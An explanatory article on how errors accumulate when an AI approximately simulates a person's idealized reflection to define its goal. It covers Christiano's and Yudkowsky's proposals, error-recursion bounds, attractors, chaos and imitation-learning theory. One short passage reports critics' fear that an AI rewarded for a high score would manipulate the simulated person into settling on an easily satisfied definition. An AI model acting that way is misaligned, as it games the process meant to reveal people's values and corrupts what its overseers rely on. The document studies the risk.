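# Error accumulation in approximate simulations of idealized human reflection

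## Simulated reflection and the errors it can contain

Idealized reflection is the thinking a person would do with more time, more knowledge and better conditions than anyone actually has. Its outcome counts as the person's considered values, meaning what they would care about after thinking the matter through. The idea is old in moral philosophy. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman and the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the most closely related views. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ideal-advisor theories are based on what a better-informed version of the person would recommend.

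A very capable AI needs a goal, but nobody can write out human values in full. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have therefore taken up idealized reflection as an indirect way to define the goal. The AI should simulate this reflection to find the values people would reach, and then serve those values. Any such simulation is approximate. At each stage, the simulated person may think something slightly different from what the real person would have thought, and the next stage starts from there. These errors may grow or fade over a long simulation, and if the final values contain too much error, they are no longer worth pursuing.

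### Why define a goal by reflection

*Extrapolated volition* is what a person or group would want after idealized reflection. Arbital introduces the term with an example in which someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, guessing that the person would want it if they could see the shelves. This example extrapolates what someone would want if they knew more facts. The entry also considers what they would want if they had considered more arguments and could better judge their validity, and if they knew themselves better and had somewhat more self-control.

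The argument for giving an AI extrapolated volition as its goal, rather than a fixed list of good things, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had instructed a superintelligence (an AI far more able than any human), they would have told it to promote the personal virtues of their day, such as a glorious death in battle. Instructions written now would probably look just as regrettable in a million years. A Greek who had noticed that people change their minds could have done better by having the machine work out what the Greeks would come to think. Asking it for "what is right" would have achieved nothing, because a machine needs a question it can compute.

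Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the same idea as a utility function, which gives every possible world a number, higher for better. The utility of a world *w* is how good the speaker would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. The definition is indirect because a person's preferences probably have no simple specification, and if they do have one, the person doesn't know what it is.

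### Christiano's 2012 proposal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the definition exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, rather than the goal itself.

The construction starts with a record of the inputs one person receives and how they respond. A finite record can't determine a mind, because countless programs would reproduce it, including some that output nonsense after the last entry. Christiano chooses the simplest model consistent with the observed behaviour. The hope is that a short program that reproduces a great deal of someone's behaviour does so by working as that person does, in the respects that matter.

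*Human Minds are Fragile* contains an objection to this step. Small changes to a brain can transform a person's moral intuitions, as injuries to the frontal lobe or the amygdala show, so the simplest program that keeps acting as a given brain would may be as hard to identify as human values themselves. Christiano replied that fragility makes the task easier, because if a slightly wrong model predicts badly, a few observations rule it out. Randomly flipping bits in a computer ruins it, but that doesn't make working computers hard to predict. This is a good reply for any defect that shows up in recorded behaviour. It is weaker for a defect that stays hidden in ordinary life and appears only after the simulated person has spent decades with a machine no human has ever owned, since the record contains nothing from such a life.

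Christiano places the model in a simulated environment with ample time and an extremely powerful computer, and lets it think. The simulated person can study philosophy, write programs, and even design better reasoners and hand the question on to them, if that seems wise. The simulated person also works on questions such as which moral theory is true and how to weigh one value against another, so the people who build the AI don't have to answer them first.

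The simulated person's final verdict serves as the AI's utility function. In the 2012 version, the output is a single number. The person can make that number depend on what happens in the outside world, and the AI then acts to make it high.

No computer could run this program to its end, but the AI doesn't need to try. *The formal goal is a pointer* responds to the objection that such goals are uncomputable by arguing that designers only need to point an AI firmly at someone's values, and a capable AI will work out what those values are. Christiano similarly argued that an AI that cannot predict the outcome of a very long deliberation can still assign probabilities to its possible outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result. For example, if the AI thinks the reflection would very likely end by condemning some practice, it can avoid that practice today.

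This moves the approximation elsewhere, and error can now enter at two points. The model that the data pick out may differ from the person, and the AI's estimate of what the model would conclude may differ from what it would actually conclude. Either error can produce a simulated train of thought that doesn't belong to the person whose values are at stake. Christiano claimed that the proposal was the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

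### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eight years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a similar goal for all of humankind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI to act on what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would start from a complete readout of each brain, or an approximate model of each mind, and apply a process Yudkowsky calls the *dynamic*, whose workings the essay leaves mostly open. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on wishes that many extrapolated people strongly share and few strongly oppose. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, sets more demanding conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, consider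 all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly.

Three terms from the 2004 essay are useful for describing any simulated reflection. *Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, a man might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance the person would readily agree with the wish, and at medium distance it would seem obvious to them, but only after long education and argument. At long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

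An approximate simulation distorts the measurement of spread in particular. A noisy model gives varying answers even where the real person would be decided, so the spread an AI measures over many runs combines the person's own indecision with the model's noise. A model that errs in the same direction on every run shows no spread. These distortions matter because Yudkowsky uses spread and muddle as warning signs, and wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer when they are too high.

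### One step of reflection

Dividing a long deliberation into steps makes it easier to follow an error through it. A *reflective step* is one unit of simulated thought, such as a day of deliberation or one answered question, that takes the person's current views and returns revised ones. *F* is the true step, the one the person would take, and *G* is the simulated step. From a state of mind *x*, the person would move to *F(x)*, then to *F(F(x))*, and so on for *T* steps, where *T* is the *horizon*. The simulation moves to *G(x)*, then to *G(G(x))*. The *per-step error*, ε, is the distance between *F(x)* and *G(x)* when both start from the same *x*. *Drift* is the distance between the two histories after many steps, by which time they no longer start each step from the same state. Drift can be large when ε is small, or small when ε is fairly large, depending on whether each step enlarges or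 shrinks the differences already present.

Christiano's later essay *implementing our considered judgment* describes a more elaborate step, in which a person has a few days to answer one question with the help of a computer, friends, and an oracle that immediately returns the person's own considered judgment on any other question. For example, to decide whether White wins from some chess position, the person can ask the oracle about the position that follows each possible move. The oracle's answers come from the same procedure, repeated for later positions until checkmate, where the answer is obvious. If *J* is the oracle and *R[J]* is the set of answers the person would give with its help, then *R[J] = J* means that more reflection changes nothing and the person has reached a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, but that *J*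 may answer partly at random, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its answers are good.

### Three faults

A simulated reflection can produce wrong values because the model departed from the person, because the person would have reasoned badly even if copied perfectly, or because its designers chose the idealized conditions badly.

*Modelling error* occurs when the approximation makes the model differ from the person, so that *G* differs from *F* in the notation above. For example, if a patient woman would change her mind after following a tedious argument to its end, a model that simulates her as slightly impatient could drop the argument halfway and keep her old view.

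Even a flawless simulation would reproduce the person's own bad reasoning. Christiano observes in *implementing our considered judgment* that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be little better than the child's first reaction, however many further questions the child asked the oracle. He thinks adults probably differ in kind, because an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. Early readers of the 2012 proposal wondered how anyone could be sure that an ordinary intelligent adult is above the threshold for this kind of reflection, and nobody has shown where that threshold is.

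Errors can come from badly chosen conditions. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Arbital raises the possibility of stimuli, such as a rotating spiral pattern, that change a mind without giving it any reason to change, so the rules of the reflection have to distinguish valid arguments from other things that change minds. Even a procedure that seems harmless can cause errors. One version of Christiano's later scheme trains a predictor on the person's answers to random questions. Almost every random string is gibberish, so a person who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method will infer that something strange is going on, and may not answer as they normally would.

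Modelling error interacts with both of the others. The model's predictions are worst in conditions unlike those in its data, so choosing a strange environment tends to raise ε as well. If the person is gullible, small modelling errors can have large effects, because one misjudged premise can lead the simulated person to accept a whole system of belief that the real person would never have met. The interaction can also be favourable, since a model somewhat less gullible than the real person is a worse copy but may reach a better conclusion.

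### Kinds of modelling error

How much an error of a given size matters depends on how it arises. Suppose a model has to predict how convincing a person would find various moral arguments on a scale from 0 to 10, and the correct answer for one argument is 6.

*Random* errors scatter around the true answer. If that answer is 6, the model returns 5, 7, 6.5 and 5.5 on successive runs, and the average of many runs comes close to 6. *Systematic* errors push the answer in the same direction each time. The model returns 6.5 on every run because it is slightly more agreeable than the person, so the average stays at 6.5 however many times it runs.

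Errors *shared between copies* appear when a simulation uses many instances of one model, for example as a committee whose members check each other. The instances are all trained on the same data, so if the data cause one to misjudge a particular argument, the rest will misjudge it too. Ten copies that give the same wrong answer then look like a confident consensus. Such an error may affect only a few arguments, leaving no overall bias in the model to detect.

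Good average accuracy can hide all of these errors. In an extreme case from *implementing our considered judgment*, a predictor that answers 99.999% of random questions correctly may be wrong on every question anyone would ask, because meaningful questions make up such a tiny share of the random ones. Christiano proposes training the predictor on the same distribution of questions it will have to answer in use. This brings the measured error closer to the relevant error, at least for typical questions.

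It does not protect against errors that are *adversarially selected*, where some process searches for the inputs on which the model fails. If the model wildly overrates one argument in 100,000, a simulated person who reads a hundred random arguments will almost certainly not see an overrated one. But a simulated person who has the computer rank a million arguments by how convincing they are will find about ten overrated ones at the top of the list. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because the search selects the errors. The same essay describes the worst outcome as a "virus" *V*, an answer that leads whoever reads it to give *V* as the answer to the next question too. If *V* is the answer to every question, then *R[J] = J* and the reflection has reached an equilibrium. Christiano thinks so extreme a case is unlikely, because some questions are easy enough to answer directly,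 but he expects milder versions to become more plausible as the reflection relies more on brute-force search.

Pressure of this kind can also come from the AI that pursues the verdict. Some early critics of the 2012 proposal feared that an AI rewarded for a high score would get the hypothetical person to settle on a definition that is easy to satisfy. One reply was that the person should take no input from the AI, at least until they know how to do so safely.

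### Three standards of success

Whether a simulation has gone wrong depends on the standard it has to meet. The strictest standard, the *same train of thought*, requires that at every step the simulated person holds the views the real person would have held. A looser standard, the *same distribution of outcomes*, allows individual runs to differ from the real reflection as long as each possible conclusion comes up as often as it would have in reality. The third standard, an *endpoint the person would endorse*, allows any route to that endpoint.

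Suppose Mara has to divide an estate among three children. In a week of real thinking, she would start from equal shares, remember on the third day what her youngest son's illness costs, and settle on half for him and a quarter for each of the others. In a different mood, she might settle on sixty percent for him. She considers both divisions fair, and she would reach the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. A simulated Mara thinks of the illness at once, never considers equal shares, spends two days on an old quarrel that the real Mara would have dismissed, and settles on half every time. The simulation's train of thought is wrong from the first day, and its distribution of outcomes is off by a total variation distance of 0.3 (the largest gap between the probabilities that two processes give to any set of outcomes). The real Mara would still endorse its result,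 however long she examined it.

If chance plays a part in someone's thinking, even a perfect copy run twice would not follow the same train of thought both times, so the most anyone could ask of a copy is to reproduce the distribution of outcomes. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who studies for years in order to write the code of an AI and would probably write different AIs in different branches of a quantum universe. Reproducing the distribution still doesn't ensure a good endpoint, because an exact simulation of a bad reasoner can arrive at values that the person would reject if better informed.

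The endpoint of simulated reflection is what matters for an AI's goal, so *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a simulation as adequate if it can replace the real process in whatever use people had for it and give an expected value within a small margin of the original's. Yudkowsky notes that this makes "adequate" a value-laden word. Nobody can tell which departures from the real process are harmless without knowing something about what matters, which the simulation was meant to find out.

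It is also difficult to find someone who can reliably endorse the conclusions of a simulated reflection. The present-day person can judge short-distance conclusions, and some medium-distance ones after much explanation, but long-distance conclusions are by definition incomprehensible to them. The simulated person understands the conclusion but is an unreliable judge of it, because an error that distorted the conclusion may also have distorted their judgment. The right judge would be the real person after the real reflection, whom nobody can consult. Evidence that a long simulation ended well therefore has to be indirect. It comes from what is known about single steps and how they combine, and from reflections short enough for a living person to check.

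## How a small error grows, levels off or fades over many steps

How the errors from single steps combine depends mainly on whether a step of reflection widens or narrows existing differences. Two versions of a person who start the day with nearly the same views and spend it thinking may end it with views that are closer together or further apart. The *amplification factor*, *L*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one true step can multiply the distance between any two states of mind. If *L* is below 1, every step brings any two states closer together and is called a *contraction*.

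### The error recursion

After *t* steps the real person is in state *x* and the simulation is in state *y*, with a drift of *e(t)* between them. In the next step the person moves to *F(x)* and the simulation to *G(y)*. To compare these, it helps to consider *F(y)*, the state the person would reach by thinking for a day from the simulation's current views. *G(y)* is at most ε away from *F(y)*, because that is the model's error on this one step. *F(y)* is at most *L·e(t)* away from *F(x)*, because the same true step has acted on both states. Adding the two distances gives

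*e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε*

A simulation that starts as a perfect copy has a drift of at most ε after one step and *Lε + ε* after two. After *T* steps,

*e(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)*

When *L* is 1, the sum is *εT*. If the copy starts with an error of *e(0)*, the bound increases by *L^T·e(0)*.

For example, let a number from 0 to 10 stand for how much weight a person gives to the welfare of future generations, and let ε be 0.001. The largest possible drift is then:

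| *L* | after 100 steps | after 1,000 steps | after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | just under 0.1 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | about 2,100 | about 1.6 × 10^42 |

With *L* = 0.99, each step removes at least 1% of the existing drift. At a drift of 0.1, that 1% equals the new error of 0.001, so the drift can't grow. In general the ceiling is ε/(1 − *L*). With *L* = 1, none of the drift fades, and after 10,000 steps the simulation could be at the opposite end of the scale from the person. With *L* = 1.01, the bound passes 10 at step 464 and is uninformative from then on, because no two views on the scale are more than 10 apart. After 100 steps the three bounds are still close together, so it would be hard to predict later drift from a trial of that length.

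A more accurate model helps much less when *L* is above 1. Cutting ε to 0.0001 lowers the ceiling for *L* = 0.99 from 0.1 to 0.01. For *L* = 1, the drift takes ten times as many steps to reach a given size. For *L* = 1.01, the bound still passes 10, but at step 695 instead of step 464.

### A worst case

The same recursion appears in research on AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, since they feed the model's predictions back into it. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved the bound for processes that are partly random, so it covers a person who might decide either way on a given day. They measure how far apart two probability distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They also proved that *L*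 can be the amplification factor of the true process or of the model, whichever is smaller.

The theorem requires the model to be accurate to within ε at every state, including states that only the simulation visits. ε may rise as the simulation drifts into unfamiliar views. In imitation learning, this can make the total error grow with the square of the number of steps.

In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) avoid feeding predictions back into a robot's model by training it to predict a whole sequence of future states at once. A similar model of reflection would predict someone's views after a month directly, rather than day by day. Training it would require examples of real people before and after a month of reflection, and no such examples exist for a century of reflection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends more common precautions,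 such as keeping simulated runs short and using several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Short runs are of little use for finding out where long reflection leads. Planning systems also usually give distant rewards less weight, which limits the harm from late errors, but in reflection the endpoint is what matters.

Drift reaches the bound only if every step stretches the existing difference as much as any step could, and every new error points in the same direction as the drift. Asadi and colleagues proved that this can happen in a deterministic linear process. In many processes, the error grows less. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, trained models to predict how the states of fifty linked items change over time. They estimated amplification factors from the strength of the links and the weights of the models, and got averages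 from 8.7 for items linked in a chain to 224.9 when every item was linked to every other. A factor of 8.7 would allow a difference to grow about 10^30-fold in 32 steps. But in typical runs the error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32, and small disturbances introduced by the researchers died away. Some runs diverged, on three of the seven kinds of network. An *L* calculated from a model's parts can therefore greatly overstate how much errors will grow, and disturbing the process and measuring the effect is a more direct test.

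Nobody has measured *L* for human reflection. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between states of mind, and nobody can rerun a person's reflection from the same starting point with one belief slightly changed. Studies of whether people's views converge as they deliberate provide only indirect evidence. *L* probably also varies with the question. Yudkowsky points out that someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into millions of later decisions. But someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

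Measuring errors separately for different parts of a mind could also mislead, because the parts affect each other. Suppose an error in someone's moral beliefs shrinks to 0.9 of its size each day, and so does an error in their judgment of whom to trust. But mistaken beliefs also lead them to trust the wrong people, who then give them more mistaken beliefs, so each error adds 0.2 of its size to the other each day. If both errors have size 1 today, both have size 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 tomorrow, so they grow even though each would fade alone. Song and Cai proved a general version of this for models that predict both the states of linked items and the links between them. When the links could change, models trained with fixed links had about eleven times as much squared error after 32 steps as models trained with changing links. A simulation that updates a person's beliefs but never their trust in others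 could go wrong in the same way.

### Bias and noise

The recursion includes the size of each error but not its direction. With *L* = 1, a model that errs by 0.001 in the same direction at every step drifts by 0.001 × *T*, or 10 after 10,000 steps. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel. The typical size of their sum then grows as √*T*, so after 10,000 steps it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

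With *L* = 0.99, a constant bias can move the simulation 0.1 from the true path, while independent errors of the same size typically leave it within about 0.007. With *L* above 1, independence doesn't help much, because the process enlarges early errors before later ones can cancel them.

A harmful bias can be too small to notice among random errors. Suppose a model's random errors are typically 0.001 per step, and it also has a bias of 0.00001 per step. With *L* = 1, each contributes about 0.1 to the drift after 10,000 steps. To distinguish the bias from the random errors, a tester would have to compare well over 10,000 simulated steps with what the real person thought, and so would have to observe at least as much real reflection as the simulation was meant to replace.

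The errors may not be independent either, because the same model produces every step and starts each one from a state partly shaped by its earlier errors. If each error persists for 100 steps before another replaces it, the typical drift after 10,000 steps is 1 rather than 0.1.

### Failures that spoil everything after them

Some failures are all-or-nothing. A simulated person might accept an argument that forbids them ever to reconsider it, or read the kind of self-reproducing answer that Christiano called a virus. Here ε is the probability that a step fails, rather than a distance. If each step fails independently and nothing repairs the damage, the probability of at least one failure in *T* steps is

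*1 − (1 − ε)^T*

With a failure chance of ε = 0.001 per step, a simulation has more likely than not failed by step 693, and its chance of completing 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of completing them, the model would have to fail no more than about once in every 95,000 steps.

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* uses the same reasoning to explain why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. If every step has the same chance of ending the attempt, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed this explanation, later withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, so they do better at long tasks than a constant rate would predict.

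The average failure rate can fall over time just because some simulations are more reliable than others. Suppose half of all simulations have a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each step, and the other half have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average failure rate starts at about 1 in 200, and if it stayed there, fewer than 1% of the simulations would survive 1,000 steps. But about 45% would survive, because the fragile ones fail early and leave the reliable ones. In simulated reflection, the rate might instead rise if the person moves on to questions increasingly unlike the model's training data.

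### The cost of damping errors

A contraction also shrinks the differences between people. Suppose Ana starts at 3 and Ben at 8 on the scale for future generations, and the same step with *L* = 0.99 acts on both. After 1,000 steps they are at most about 0.0002 apart. After 10,000 steps their disagreement is too small to notice, so a simulation that started from the wrong person would give practically the same answer.

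This is fine if Ana and Ben disagreed only because one of them had made a mistake. But if two people can have different considered values without either being wrong, the process has erased a difference it was supposed to find. A process with *L* = 1 could keep them 5 apart forever, but it could also preserve every modelling error. If each step depends only on the current state, it has the same effect on a conviction as on an error that produces the same state.

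Reflection might damp some differences but not others. For example, it might halve factual mistakes at every step but leave errors in a person's basic concerns unchanged. With ε = 0.001 for each, the drift in factual beliefs would never exceed 0.002, while errors in the basic concerns, which reflection was supposed to preserve, could add up to 10.

People may differ in how they reflect as well as in where they start. Perhaps each of Ana's steps takes her 1% of the way back toward 3 from wherever she is, and each of Ben's takes him 1% of the way back toward 8. Contraction then removes passing moods and most simulation errors but leaves each person's values in place. This keeps people distinct only if the model captures each person's way of reflecting closely enough that its error on a single step is small compared with the difference between their steps. From the same starting state, Ana's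 step and Ben's would differ by 0.05, which is large compared with an ε of 0.001. But if Ana has a sister whose views always return to 3.2, their steps would differ by only 0.002, and an error of 0.001 in each model could give both sisters the same final values.

### Several attractors

An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, toward which a repeated process moves from many starting points. Reflection could have more than one. Suppose everyone who starts below 5 on a scale of concern for animals eventually settles at 2, and everyone who starts above 5 settles at 8. If the real person is at 7 and the simulation is at 6.7, both go to 8 and the error of 0.3 disappears. If the person is at 5.1 and the simulation at 4.8, the error is also 0.3, but the two end up 6 apart even if the simulation makes no further mistakes.

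No single *L* describes such a process well, because differences shrink near 2 and 8 and grow near 5. *L* is a worst case over all states, so its value comes from the boundary, and the bound becomes useless even for people who never go near it. A particular person's distance from the boundary matters more, and it changes over time. The person at 5.1 moves away from the boundary as they reflect, so an error that would change the outcome on the first day may be harmless a month later.

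The difference between bias and noise matters especially near a boundary. Suppose an attractor lies 0.05 from a boundary, and *L* is 0.99 around it. A constant bias of 0.001 could move the simulation up to 0.1 off course, which is far enough to cross the boundary. Independent errors of the same size typically move it by only 0.007, so a crossing would be very unlikely.

Yudkowsky thinks that where there are several attractors, an AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. To find out whether a person is near a boundary between attractors, it could run the simulation many times from slightly different starting views. If some runs end at 2 and others at 8, it shouldn't commit to either. Repeated runs won't reveal a bias that pushes every run across the same boundary.

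### Chaos and brain emulation

In a *chaotic* process, small differences grow exponentially on average, but the states stay within a limited range. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) distinguishes this from instability of the whole process. Nearby paths separate but stay close to the same attractor, and their long-run statistics are stable. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is fairly predictable. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) therefore tries to preserve the long-run statistics of a chaotic process rather than match its exact path.

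A model can be accurate at each step and still get the long-run statistics wrong. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural networks on the Lorenz system, a simple three-equation model of atmospheric convection. One network had an average error below 5% on test points, but over a long run it followed paths unlike those of the true system. The Wasserstein distance between its long-run distribution and the true one was 18.97. This fell to 0.68 when the researchers also trained the network to match how the true step responds to small changes in the state. Noisy training data can cause a similar problem. In the experiments in *Watch your neighbors* (2026), models with ordinary training settled into long-run distributions of their own, which became less accurate as the noise increased.

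The corresponding test for a simulated person is whether a slightly different piece of evidence changes the model's view as much as it would change the person's. A model that answers thousands of questions correctly may still change its view too little or too much when the evidence changes. If the person's reflection were chaotic, they would never settle on a view. A simulation with the right statistics could then show an AI how often the person would hold each view, but not which view to act on.

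Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) address the same problem in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a particular brain in software. They note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so an emulation probably couldn't follow the original brain's exact path for long. They suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave as the original might have behaved, and this noise evidently doesn't stop people from having meaningful thoughts.

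By this standard, an emulation can round its numbers as long as the rounding errors are smaller than the brain's electrical noise, and an ordinary random-number generator can probably replace the brain's own randomness. The emulation may even work without the pattern of brain activity at the moment of scanning, though with some amnesia for the time just before. Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

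How much more an emulation can leave out depends on *scale separation*, which means that a system's larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details at smaller scales. Computers have it, because one can follow their logic operations without tracking the electric currents that carry them out, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an assumption that the brain has scale separation, and they cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. In *Misbehaving Machines*, a reply to the roadmap, Corry Shores suggests that trying to emulate a brain could reveal whether neural randomness is too wild for a complete copy.

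Errors that are each smaller than the brain's noise can still add up to more than the noise over a long reflection. If they all point the same way and nothing damps them, their total grows in proportion to *T*, while the noise grows only as √*T*. An omission that is harmless over a few days may also matter over a longer period. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days, because that growth takes more than a week. A simulated person who reflects for years might need it.

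## What imitation-learning theory proves about long runs

A model's own mistakes can carry it into states that its training data never covered, where its per-step error may be much larger. The theory of *imitation learning* deals with this problem. In imitation learning, a model learns to act like an expert from records of the expert's behaviour. The "expert" is whoever the model has to copy, skilled or not. In a simulated reflection, that is the person whose values the AI is trying to find.

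The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model on records of what an expert did to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to show than to specify. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training a language model to predict the next piece of a text is also behaviour cloning. The experts in that case are the people who wrote the text. A simulated person trained on records of real thinking would be a behaviour clone too.

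### How a small error rate can cost T²ε

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result. Suppose a model copies an expert's decisions over *T* steps, and each step is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible. Here ε is the probability that the model decides differently from the expert in a state drawn at random from the expert's own runs.

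If the expert and the model start in the same state and meet the same chance events, their histories are identical for as long as the model decides as the expert would, so the model stays in the kind of state it trained on. The histories separate at the first different decision. The model may then enter states that its data never covered, where ε doesn't limit its errors, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step.

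Let ε(*t*) be the error rate at step *t* on the expert's states. The histories separate at step *t* with a probability of at most ε(*t*), and this costs at most the *T* − *t* + 1 steps that are left, including the current one. The total extra cost is therefore at most

*Σ ε(t)·(T − t + 1) ≤ T·Σ ε(t) = T²ε*

The last step holds because the *T* error rates average ε and so add up to *Tε*.

With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the bound is 100 lost steps out of 1,000. A model that made mistakes at the rate ε in every state it reached, including unfamiliar ones, would average *Tε* = 0.1 mistakes per run. The quadratic bound would fall to 0.1 only if ε were one in ten million.

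A loss of 100 steps is possible if all the errors come at the start. A 10% chance of a mistake at step 1 and no chance of one later averages 0.0001 per step, but a tenth of the runs lose every step. If the error rate is 0.0001 at every step, the worst-case loss is about 48 steps. About 90% of runs then contain no mistake, and the rest lose about half their steps on average. A tester who watched a few runs would probably see nothing wrong.

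### DAgger: asking the expert about the model's own states

Training on more recordings of the expert doesn't necessarily help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a model to steer in a kart-racing game by cloning a human player. The model kept falling off the track however many laps they recorded, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, a model trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching them, so the model had no examples of what to do right in front of one.

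Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first model on the record.
2. The model performs the task, and the researchers record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The researchers add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole collection.
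5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep whichever model performs best on validation data.

In early rounds the expert can also make some of the decisions during step 2, because the first models are poor and would otherwise fill the data with states that later models never visit. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger had produced a model that never fell off the track. A model trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

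The guarantee for DAgger depends on *u*, the most harm one wrong decision can do if the expert makes every later decision. If the model makes the first eleven decisions instead of the first ten, and the expert makes the rest, the outcome changes only if the model gets the eleventh wrong, and the added harm is at most *u*. Replacing the expert with the model for a whole run takes *T* such changes, one per decision. If ε is now the model's error rate in the states it reaches itself, the total added harm is at most *uTε*.

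With *u* = 5 and the same ε and *T* as before, this bound is 0.5. The bound is linear in *T* as long as *u* stays small when *T* grows, which happens if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run even when the expert takes over afterward, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is *T²ε* again. For reflection, *u* is small if the real person would soon notice and undo a mistake after taking over the line of thought that contains it.

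DAgger also needs a model that can match the expert on all the collected states, a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, and an expert who can answer in every round. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

### Learning from whole runs

For over a decade, researchers usually concluded that a model without access to the expert during training had to accept the quadratic penalty. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can often avoid it by using the *logarithmic loss*, the standard loss for training language models. If the model gave probability *p* to what the expert did, the loss for that decision is log(1/*p*), which is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and 6.9 when *p* is 0.001. Training minimizes the sum of these losses over all steps of all recorded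 runs. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so minimizing the sum finds the model that gives the complete runs the highest probability.

Their guarantee depends on the total reward in a run, which lies between 0 and some number *R*. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the researchers choose among *M* candidate models, one of which is exactly right. After training on *n* complete runs, the model's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

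*8R·log(2M/δ)/n*

except with probability δ. *T* doesn't appear in this formula. With a trillion candidate models, *R* = 1, δ = 0.01 and 5,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is at most about 0.05, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is consistent with the *T²ε* result. That bound starts from the average error per step, and it is worst when the mistakes fall in many different runs, because each mistake then spoils a separate run. The logarithmic loss limits the share of runs that contain any mistake. If that share is 0.0001, the expected loss can't exceed 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 steps. The proof also uses the fact that the expert and the model share a history until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same on the expert's runs as on the model's, so moving to unfamiliar states adds no further penalty.

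The dependence on *T* can return through *R* or through *M*. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* is *T*. If each step needs a separate model of its own, the number of possible combinations makes log *M* grow in proportion to *T*. For an expert who never acts at random, the guaranteed shortfall grows as follows:

| | one model for all steps | a separate model for each step |
|---|---|---|
| total reward at most 1 | not at all | with *T* |
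| up to 1 per step | with *T* | with *T*² |

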